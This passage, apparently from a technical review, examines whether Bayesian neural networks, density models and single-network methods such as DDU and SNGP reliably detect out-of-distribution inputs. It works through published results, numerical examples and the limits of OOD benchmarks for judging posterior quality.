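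None of this shows that uncertainty spreads the same way around photographs. A cat is still recognisable in a photograph with added noise, so a network could learn to be uncertain about grainy pictures and stay confident about pictures of airplanes.

Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, take the idea a step further by giving the context points labels. They ask what weights would be plausible if the network's scores at every context point had been observed to be zero, and use the answer as the prior for ordinary training. This adds the penalty

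(τ/2) Σ fₖᵀ K⁻¹ fₖ

where fₖ holds the scores for class k at the context points, K measures how similar those points are in the network's features, and τ sets the strength. For a single context image with K = 4 and τ = 1, scores of 4 for "cat" and −4 for "dog" cost 4 nats, while scores of zero cost nothing. Zero scores mean a 50/50 prediction.

If every network predicts 50/50, the mutual information is zero, as it was for the blurred photograph. Rudner and colleagues evaluated single networks without any distribution over weights. Their prior can flag an unfamiliar image without using epistemic uncertainty.

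Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, used real outliers instead of noise or context points. They had noticed that BNNs detect unfamiliar images less well than the best non-Bayesian methods, and suspected this was because the non-Bayesian methods had seen outliers during training. The standard technique for training on outliers, called outlier exposure, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the network for assigning equal probability to all classes on a set of outlier images.

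They tried four ways of giving the same information to a BNN. The simplest adds a class called "none" and labels every outlier with it. Two others keep the original classes and label the outliers "all classes equally likely". One of these changes only how outliers are labelled, while the other uses a labelling scheme that also covers the ordinary images. The last adds each outlier to the training set once for every class, with a different class label each time, which gives the same loss as outlier exposure up to a constant factor.

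The outliers came from a shrunken version of ImageNet, and the tests used six other datasets. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The ordinary network used outlier exposure, and the others used the "none" class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no outliers | CIFAR-10, with outliers | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, with outliers |
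|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4 | 22.8 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6 | 20.1 | 81.3 | 47.4 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 60.3 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 43.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 17.0 | 73.3 | 44.4 |

Without outliers in training, neither the Laplace approximation nor the sampler did better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Training with outliers greatly improved all of them. Giving both kinds of network the same outlier loss is the fairest test of what the Bayesian part contributes. With that loss, the Laplace approximation accepted 23.3% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network accepted 22.8%, so the distribution over weights did not improve detection. It did improve calibration on ordinary images, and in a two-dimensional example it reduced overconfidence far from the data, where the ordinary network trained on outliers still made very confident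 predictions.

Is this still a prior? Write the objective as

log p(D | w) + log p(w) + L(w; outliers)

We can group the last term with the first, which treats the outliers as extra data, or with the second, which makes them part of a prior that prefers weights giving even predictions on those images. The sum, and therefore the posterior, is the same either way. Kristiadi and colleagues reject the second reading in a footnote, partly because priors that depend on data are controversial and partly because it makes variational inference awkward. These objections are reasonable, but they concern how the term is classified. A function-space prior with a context set and a likelihood with an outlier set both require someone to collect unfamiliar inputs first.

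It is less clear how good the collection of outliers has to be. Kristiadi and colleagues also made outliers by shuffling, blurring and rescaling the training images. With these, the Laplace approximation with a "none" class accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, not much worse than with ImageNet. But one of the other schemes, trained on the same artificial outliers, accepted 93.7% of unfamiliar images on house numbers, compared with 17.1% without outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where to get outliers for a specialised problem such as medical analysis.

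Li and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network flagged bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the extra class. Training on one set of outliers can therefore leave a network unable to flag outliers of other kinds.

### A prior that knows too much

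The approaches described so far require someone to specify where the unfamiliar inputs are. D'Angelo and Henning argue that flagging these inputs also reduces accuracy, because the knowledge that helps a model generalise removes its uncertainty where it has no data.

Their example is a function known to be periodic. They fitted it with an RBF kernel, which ignores this knowledge, and with the exp-sine-squared kernel

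k(x, x′) = exp( −2 sin²(π|x − x′| / p) / l² )

where p is the period. Two inputs a whole number of periods apart have a correlation of exactly 1, so a label at one of them is as good as a label at the other. The periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on withheld data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. Its log marginal likelihood, a common criterion for choosing between models, was −23.5 against −27.6, which makes the data about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior. But its uncertainty no longer showed where the data had been.

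The error figures varied a good deal between runs (by 0.008 and 0.016), so the exact ratio means little, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. D'Angelo and Henning relate this mechanism to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected error using its training error and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A narrow prior that already contains the right functions keeps this divergence small, whereas detection needs a prior rich enough to contain functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

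The conflict in this example arises only when the prior treats the pattern as exact. Suppose the modeller allows for departures from the pattern by adding a small RBF term with a variance of 0.1. Sun and colleagues used a sum of this kind in their sine-wave experiment. The table gives the posterior variance with one training input at 1, a noise variance of 0.01, a period of 2 and length scales of 1.

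| Input | RBF | Periodic | Periodic plus small RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training input) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

If the label at 1 is 1, the three priors predict about 0, 0.99 and 0.90 at an input of 11. The combined prior therefore extends the pattern almost as well as the purely periodic one, but its variance is 20 times as high at 11 as at the training input. Far from the data, its variance stays at 0.1 or more, however well the data determine the periodic part. A modeller who is only fairly confident of the pattern can therefore extrapolate it and still flag unfamiliar inputs, while one who is certain of it loses the ability to flag them.

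### Pixels that were always black

The periodic prior generalises well but is poor at flagging unfamiliar inputs. The usual Gaussian prior on a network's weights can flag them well but generalise poorly. In the large HMC study of image classifiers, the near-exact posterior was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 test images, but on the most heavily pixelated versions of those images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this reversal in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

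Their explanation begins with the handwritten digits of MNIST, where some pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every image. If the prior treats each weight independently, the weights on these pixels keep their prior distribution, so every sampled network has random values for them. Ordinary training instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, and since a Gaussian prior peaks at zero, it pushes the unused weights to zero.

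The difference affects the output only when a border pixel is nonzero. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 3 reaches 100 such pixels, and their weights have a prior variance of 0.01. Each hidden unit then receives an extra random input with a variance of 100 × 0.01 × 9 = 9. A ReLU unit that gets −1 from the rest of the image would be off without the noise. With it, the unit is on in 37% of the sampled networks, and its average output across all samples rises from 0 to 0.76. In the ordinary network, the unit stays off because the unused weights are zero.

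Averaging over the posterior doesn't cancel these errors, because the network is not linear in its weights. The errors do cancel in the mean in Bayesian linear regression and GP regression, and Izmailov and colleagues note that the problem largely doesn't affect such models.

Permanently black pixels are the simplest case. If any weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images, the matching combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. In convolutional networks, the same holds for small patches of the image. Noise tends to break these regularities, while rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them. The accuracy figures fit this pattern. For convolutional networks on MNIST, one version of the BNN did no better than guessing on brightened and foggy digits, where a deep ensemble was still more than 90% accurate. BNNs were most competitive on shifted, scaled and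 rotated digits.

Very small training sets cause a similar problem, because many combinations of pixels happen to be constant in them. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and ordinary training was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate.

The case for Bayesian detection relies on this same mechanism, in which weights that the data never constrained make the networks disagree once an unfamiliar feature appears. Here the networks disagree about images that a person can still read easily. Izmailov and colleagues regard that as a failure of uncertainty as well as of accuracy, since a good model should not be uncertain about a digit with a little noise on it. The mechanism also explains why cruder methods cope better. A deep ensemble, for example, averages networks whose unused weights are all close to zero.

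Their remedy is a new prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. Weights get a wide prior in directions along which the training images vary and a very narrow one in directions along which they don't. With ε = 0.0001, the random contribution in the example above has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

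EmpCov made the BNNs competitive with deep ensembles, and it helped most with noise and with images from related datasets. But the BNNs still did worse than ordinarily trained networks on images with altered contrast, and the prior helped convolutional networks on MNIST only a little until the researchers added another constraint. It also didn't help when the training images contained a misleading clue to the label, because the clue varied a lot and so received a wide prior.

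If the remedy makes the sampled networks all ignore the border pixels, they can't disagree about an object that appears there, so their disagreement can't flag it. The experiments did not measure this effect on detection.

### One score for two purposes

Training on outliers can have the same kind of drawback. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, though not on MNIST digits. But it reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%, and also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. This seems natural, since a network trained to be unsure about a broad collection of images may also become unsure about unusual images of classes it knows, such as a cartoon of a dog.

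The harm to predictive performance varies, however. In the experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.8% to 94.6%, and the "none" class lowered the Laplace approximation's from 94.8% to 94.0%. Outlier training improved calibration on corrupted images, where they did not measure accuracy. Rudner and colleagues report that their function-space regularisation gave near-perfect detection of new classes and also improved generalisation under covariate shift. Three of those four researchers later wrote the critique with Li. Izmailov and colleagues add that deep ensembles beat single networks at both detection and generalisation under shift, so improving one need not damage the other.

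Part of the conflict comes from using the classifier's confidence both as a prediction and as a flag for unfamiliar inputs. If low confidence is the flag, a pencil drawing of a dog can be flagged only if the classifier gives "dog" a low probability. The classifier may still choose the right label, with a split of 55/45 for example, but its probabilities will score worse. A correct label at 0.55 has a log loss of 0.86 bits, compared with 0.07 bits at 0.95.

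This particular conflict goes away if the model reports its prediction and the input's unfamiliarity as separate numbers. Suppose a classifier with a "none" class gives the drawing 0.06 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.70 for "none". The 0.70 flags the drawing as unfamiliar, while "dog" is still four times as probable as "cat". When Kristiadi and colleagues did not separate the two, the "none" class took probability away from the true class on corrupted images and made the network look badly calibrated. They suggest measuring calibration only where the "none" probability is low. In regression, the mean and the variance already provide the two numbers. The combined periodic kernel uses both, and so does the noise-contrastive prior, which stays centred on the original label but has a wider spread.

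Designers build image classifiers and augment their training data so that the predictions stay the same when an object moves or the lighting changes. Li and colleagues point out that the better this works, the less any quantity computed from the predictions can reveal such a change. A second output does not by itself remove this difficulty.

Every prior also determines how a classifier responds when a border pixel that was dark in every training image lights up. The cause may be camera noise, which the classifier should ignore, or the edge of an unfamiliar object, which it should flag. The training images contain neither, so the likelihood cannot distinguish them. An independent Gaussian prior lets every such pixel affect the prediction, while EmpCov lets almost none. Choosing between these priors requires knowing what the classifier will encounter in use.

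## Does modelling the inputs themselves solve the problem?

A posterior over weights doesn't estimate how common an input is. To recognise improbable inputs, it seems simpler to estimate p(x) directly and flag any input with a low density. This avoids having to find a prior that makes the plausible networks disagree about airplanes but not about cats.

### A density instead of a posterior

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed a simple method of this kind, known as DDU. It needs only one network:

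1. Train a classifier in the usual way, but with a smoothness constraint that links distances between its features to distances between images.
2. Pass the training images through the trained network once and record the feature vector z of each, taken from the last convolutional layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each class by computing the mean and covariance of its feature vectors.
4. For a new image, compute the density of its features, q(z) = Σ q(z | y) q(y), where q(y) is the weight of class y. A low density counts as high epistemic uncertainty.
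5. If the density is high, use the entropy of the classifier's prediction as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, don't trust the prediction.

Suppose the cat and dog classifier has a single feature, which follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on −2 for cats and +2 for dogs. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common.

| Image | Feature | Cat / dog, in percent | Entropy, in bits | Density |
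|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | −2 | 99.97 / 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Blurred animal | 0 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.054 |
| Unfamiliar image | 8 | 0 / 100 | 0.00 | 0.000000003 |

The classifier labels the unfamiliar image a dog with complete confidence, but the density of the image's features is more than 60 million times lower than that of the clear cat image.

DDU has no distribution over weights, although four of its five authors, including Gal, belonged to OATML, the Oxford group that had done much to promote Bayesian deep learning. They justify using a density by defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that should be high at an unseen input and fall once that input joins the training set. Uncertainty measured by density behaves this way, but posterior variance need not. In the straight-line model without an intercept, the posterior variance at 0 is zero even though 0 is absent from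 the training set, whereas a density estimate would flag it. Li and colleagues' objection that unlimited data remove epistemic uncertainty also does not apply to the density, because more data only make the estimate of p(x) more accurate.

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why the entropy of a single network is an unreliable substitute. Suppose an ensemble gives two images the same total entropy but one of them higher mutual information. The average entropy of the individual networks must then be lower for that image, so at least one network has lower entropy for it than for the other image. In the earlier example, each network had an entropy of 0.08 bits for the airplane and 1 bit for the blurred animal. Someone relying on the entropy of just one of those networks would have rated the airplane as more familiar than the animal.

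They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC on three other datasets. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is Liu and colleagues' network with a Gaussian process as its last layer.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
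| Five networks, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU matched the five-network ensemble using a single network. Its advantage over a single network's entropy was larger when many familiar images were ambiguous. An active learning test used each score to select digits for labelling from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels with DDU's density, but never passed about 50% with an ordinary network's entropy, which favours ambiguous digits.

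### Feature collapse

The density can reveal an airplane only if the airplane's features differ from those of cats and dogs, and training a classifier does not require it to preserve that difference. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) counts the ability to ignore irrelevant features among the strengths of such networks. If the single feature in the example measures ear shape, and the network responds to an airplane's tail fin as it would to a cat's ear, the airplane has a feature value of −2 and gets the same density as the clear cat, an effect researchers call feature collapse.

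Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed that training can encourage it. They studied networks whose features feed into a GP, trained together with the GP. The training objective contains the term

−½ log det( K + s²I )

where K holds the kernel values among the training images' features. With two training images and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.02 if their features are uncorrelated and 0.04 if the correlation is 0.99. Moving the two images together in feature space therefore improves this term by about 1.6 nats. The term that rewards a good fit tends to a constant by the end of training, so it no longer opposes the move. In a two-dimensional test, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane into a line, and a point from an unrelated region landed on top of the training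 data.

The usual remedy is to require that the feature map h roughly preserves distances:

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the image from greatly changing the features. Both bounds are fairly easy to enforce in networks built from residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, each block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Spectral normalisation controls α by limiting how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

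This guarantee is weak in a deep network. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the network can shrink one distance about a thousandfold and stretch another 58-fold. The proof also requires as many features as pixels, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks usually have fewer. They consider strict preservation impossible and probably undesirable, since a very tight limit pushes the network towards copying its input. SNGP also leaves batch normalisation unconstrained, which van Amersfoort and colleagues found can stretch distances up to about 12-fold in a trained network.

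Several methods combine the constraint with a distance-based score. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives each class a centre in feature space and scores an input by its distance to the nearest one. Mukhoti and colleagues object that an ambiguous image lies between two centres and can be as far from the nearest one as an unfamiliar image is.

SNGP approximates its GP with a finite number of random cosine features. This turns the GP into a linear model, whose posterior variance shrinks everywhere as data accumulate, as in the straight-line model. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a regression problem with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as at the data. Their own method, DUE, instead approximates the GP with a small set of representative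 inputs, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high in both cases.

### Does the constraint work?

The same paper provides the most striking evidence for the constraint. One existing method's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers was 0.498 without the constraint, which is no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained networks also had a different architecture without residual connections, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections help by themselves.

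*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) casts further doubt by reporting that the strength of the constraint did not correlate strongly with detection or calibration. Methods based on the distribution of features were poorly calibrated under gradually increasing shifts. SNGP was the only single-network method whose uncertainty was consistently better calibrated than ordinary entropy.

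Recent assessments disagree about these methods. Gillis and Trappenberg describe SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods, with detection as good as a deep ensemble's, but the benchmark in *probly* is less favourable. The table gives the benchmark's AUROC figures for new classes that are similar to the training classes (near) or very different (far).

| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far | ImageNet: near / far |
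|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 / 0.912 | 0.777 / 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 / 0.935 | 0.681 / 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.847 / 0.884 | 0.752 / 0.767 |
| Variational BNN | 0.828 / 0.835 | 0.748 / 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 / 0.928 | 0.783 / 0.820 |

SNGP scored below the ordinary network in all four columns. DDU did about as well as the ensemble on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it was much worse than the ordinary network at detecting similar classes. The ImageNet networks started from standard pretrained weights, so a smoothness constraint may have had little effect on their features. Spectral normalisation is still used to counter feature collapse, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

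### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a network that classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training task had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis method, which fits one Gaussian per class much as DDU does, had an AUROC of 0.537.

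They did not constrain this network to preserve distances, so the result doesn't directly test DDU. But a constraint would not necessarily help. It can stop the network from giving a dog image exactly the same features as a cat image, but the density will be low only if the dog's features are far from the cats' features compared with how far the cats' features are from each other. Distances between images in pixel space don't ensure this. In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments on digits, some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some ordinary test images were.

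On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images to measure how much information the features contain for telling them apart. Even with unfamiliar images in its training data and features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from similar classes. They call this shortfall irreducible for any method based on those features. That claim is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot.

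The other cause is that most features don't help detect any particular kind of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals, so no one could have chosen the right directions from the training images alone.

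### Likelihoods of whole images

A generative model doesn't rely on the classifier's features. It is trained to produce images like those in its training set, and many such models can compute a likelihood for any image. Using low likelihood to flag out-of-distribution images can fail badly. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

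One explanation is that the models estimate density badly where they have no data. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models learning local correlations between pixels rather than the content of an image. They found a similar failure in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The model had trained only on ImageNet, but it often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately, so its loss failed to flag them as unfamiliar. The loss worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

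Even a perfect density model can miss unusual inputs, because the point of highest density need not resemble a typical sample. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin. But nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of around e^1536. A detector that flags low densities would never flag the origin, even though samples almost never land near it.

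Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed a test for "typicality", which flags images whose log-density is far above or below the average. This test flags the origin. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property one checks. The origin looks extremely unusual if one checks distance from the origin, but the average of its coordinates is exactly what one would expect. The point whose coordinates are all 1 lies at the typical distance, but the average of its coordinates is 55 standard deviations too high.

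### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that better estimation cannot solve. If we describe an input by f(x) instead of x, where f is invertible, its density becomes

p(x) / |f′(x)|

Describing the inputs with different variables keeps the same information but spreads some inputs apart and pushes others together, which changes their densities. In one dimension, the size of the change depends on the derivative of the new variable with respect to the old one. In more than one dimension, a determinant replaces the derivative. For example, suppose the brightness x of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density 2x in the training data.

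| Brightness | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A density threshold can treat a dark pixel as more unusual than a bright one if we record brightness as x, equally unusual if we record x², and less unusual if we record x⁴. This matters in practice because image formats routinely store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

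Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any densities, and can completely reverse their ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test also depends on the choice of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that, with unlimited data, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on how the input is encoded. A defender of density methods can reject this and say that a good encoding is part of the method. Le Lan and Dinh themselves note that people rarely scramble their inputs to confuse a detector. But the defender then has to justify the encoding, and the training data don't identify the right one. DDU uses the classifier's features as its encoding. Rescaling or rotating these features divides all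 densities by the same constant, so the ranking of images stays the same, but a nonlinear transformation can change it.

Mutual information avoids this particular problem. If we re-encode the inputs and keep the same prior on the labelling rule, the posterior stays the same, and so does the disagreement among labelling rules drawn from it. The encoding does matter when the modeller chooses a prior, since an RBF kernel on x gives a different prior from one on x⁴.

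### A worse model that detects better

Li and colleagues' example of two Gaussians, with training inputs centred on 0 and OOD inputs on 2, also shows that fitting the training data well and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different goals. Suppose a detector models the training data as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and flags inputs with low density under this model. The AUROC can be calculated exactly:

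| Fitted mean μ | Misfit (KL divergence, in nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (true mean) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |
| −∞ | infinite | 0.921 |

The best detector has a fitted mean infinitely far below the true one. Low density then means a large x, so the detector ranks inputs as the density ratio does in this example. Fitted means of 1 and −1 fit the data equally badly, but detection is no better than chance with a mean of 1 and very close to the best possible score with a mean of −1.

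A modeller could exploit this only if they knew that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the detector with μ = −∞ would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the true mean would still give 0.855. An accurate density is therefore the safest choice when the direction is unknown, but it is not the best detector of any particular alternative.

The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the correct covariance with a generic one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as the fit worsened.

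### What a detector has to assume

The best possible detector thresholds the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, computing the ratio requires specifying the OOD distribution. Thresholding the in-distribution density alone implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, and which distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates.

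Every detector needs such an assumption. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result that no test beats chance when nothing is known about the outlier distribution. For example, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary cat and dog photographs will catch no OOD photographs if they all resemble the other 95%, and it will still raise false alarms on the 5%.

The assumption can be explicit or hidden. Outlier training expresses it through a set of example outliers. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which meet a different unexpected situation each time. Other methods compare the training density with a background density, such as a noisy version of the training distribution or the distribution implied by an image compressor.

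The user also has to decide which differences between inputs matter. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two animals are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth of the probability it gives a typical cat. Someone who wants to detect airplanes should model only "cat" and "dog", but someone looking for rare breeds needs to model the breeds too.

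For the cat and dog classifier, photographs of all kinds would be a sensible background. Properties that most photographs share, such as smooth areas of colour, raise both densities and largely cancel in the ratio, while an airplane is much more probable under the background distribution than under the cat and dog distribution. But the ratio would be unreliable for television static, which is improbable under both distributions and absent from the data used to estimate them.

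## Do out-of-distribution detection scores show that a posterior is good?

Papers that propose a new method of approximate inference often include the same test. Researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, compute its uncertainty on CIFAR-10 test images and on images from either SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or CIFAR-100, and report the AUROC. If an older method scored 0.90 and the new one scores 0.93, readers tend to conclude that the new method represents epistemic uncertainty better and is therefore closer to the true posterior.

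This conclusion follows only if the exact posterior is more uncertain about the OOD images than about the familiar ones, a poor approximation scores lower than a good one, and the chosen datasets are representative of unfamiliar inputs in general.

All three can fail in the straight-line model without an intercept, where the training inputs are −1 and +1 and the exact posterior variance is x²/101. Suppose a benchmark's OOD inputs are all at 0 or 10. The table gives the AUROC of three scores.

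| Score | All OOD inputs at 10 | Half at 10, half at 0 | All at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior variance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same variance divided by 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exact posterior can get any score from 0 to 1, depending on where the benchmark's designer puts the out-of-distribution inputs. Dividing its variance by 1,000 makes it far too confident but doesn't change any of the scores. Ranking inputs by their distance to the nearest training input gives a perfect score every time, without using a posterior.

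The AUROC also depends on which uncertainty measure researchers compute from the posterior. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, mutual information was the best measure of epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection, but a measure based on the number of wrong labels was best for active learning. A low AUROC can therefore result from the choice of measure rather than from a bad posterior.

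D'Angelo and Henning object that a few chosen datasets cannot cover much of what is OOD when the inputs have many dimensions, because everything outside the training distribution counts as OOD. There are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, and a benchmark tests tens of thousands. Nearly all the others would look like television static, which users will rarely submit. The more practical worry is whether benchmark images, such as house numbers, resemble the unfamiliar images that users will submit.

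### Different tests under one name

Farquhar and Gal sorted existing datasets and techniques into their four types of OOD data and wrote a template for stating which shifts a study covers. Blurred CIFAR-10 images would be an example of a transformed distribution, and images of anything outside the ten classes would be an example of a complement. A good posterior could reasonably have low uncertainty for a slightly blurred ship, but we would want it to have high uncertainty for a house number.

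*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) divides OOD images by whether the labelling rule stays the same, much like the division into covariate and semantic shift. An AUROC has a different meaning in each case. Under covariate shift, a model can be certain and right, and a benchmark that counts this certainty as a missed detection penalises good predictions. Under semantic shift, we can't check the model's probabilities against correct ones.

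Li and colleagues illustrated the difference with BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. They set an uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of these pairs. The same threshold accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% of those from a third, QNLI.

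Li and colleagues count both results as failures. But SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in where its sentences come from, so BART's certainty about SNLI pairs may often be justified. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the three labels don't fit that task. Certainty is a fault on QNLI, although the two error rates are almost the same.

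It is often unclear what counts as OOD for a general-purpose language model, because the training text covers much of the web and developers rarely publish it. The Samoan text in the Llama 3 experiment was unlike the fine-tuning data, but the original model's training data may have included Samoan. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of uncertainty for language models, but it tests the epistemic part of that measure for OOD detection on image classifiers. It tests the language models on questions that lack necessary information, such as "Who won the race?" A language model can be uncertain about such a question even if the question resembles its training data.

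### Photographs with several correct labels

The in-distribution inputs in a benchmark also affect the AUROC. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several things, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the photographs with more than one valid label. They then measured the uncertainty of several networks on these photographs, including four networks trained on ImageNet and a much larger one pretrained on internet-scale data.

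On average, the networks were significantly more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. When Li and colleagues tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The photographs come from the training distribution, and the networks' uncertainty is appropriate because each photograph has more than one valid label and ImageNet records only one.

The AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so we can calculate how ambiguous photographs affect it. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 when the familiar images have one valid label each and 0.6 when they have several. With the same network and posterior, the overall AUROC is 0.78 if 10% of the familiar test images are ambiguous and 0.70 if 50% are.

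This objection applies mainly to confidence and entropy, because mutual information should stay low if all the plausible networks split their probability between "keyboard" and "mouse" in the same way. But many published scores are based on confidence or entropy, including those from the large HMC study of image classifiers.

Li and colleagues also found unfamiliar images on which the networks were confident. None of their uncertainty scores did much better than chance at separating ImageNet photographs from pictures of striped textures. Across 14 networks, thresholds on logit-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. Whether these detection failures are also failures of the posterior depends on what the exact posterior would have predicted, which nobody knows for networks of this size.

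### Do good detectors have good epistemic uncertainty?

Paplhám and colleagues tested the usual inference that OOD detection measures the quality of epistemic uncertainty. If it does, methods that are good at OOD detection should also be good at finding the inputs where a prediction has high regret. Calculating regret requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't provide, so the researchers used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. If 45 of 50 people called an image a cat, for example, the researchers would take the true probability of "cat" to be 0.9.

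Their main dataset was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used DCIC, a group of eight datasets from fields such as microscopy, plankton research and tree identification, and APPA-REAL, which contains face photographs and several guesses of the age of the person in each one.

They compared 14 methods, including dropout, deep ensembles, mean-field inference, the last-layer Laplace approximation, SNGP, DDU and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to snapshots of a network's weights taken as training continues. Evidential networks, PostNet and NatPN are single networks that output a distribution over the class probabilities.

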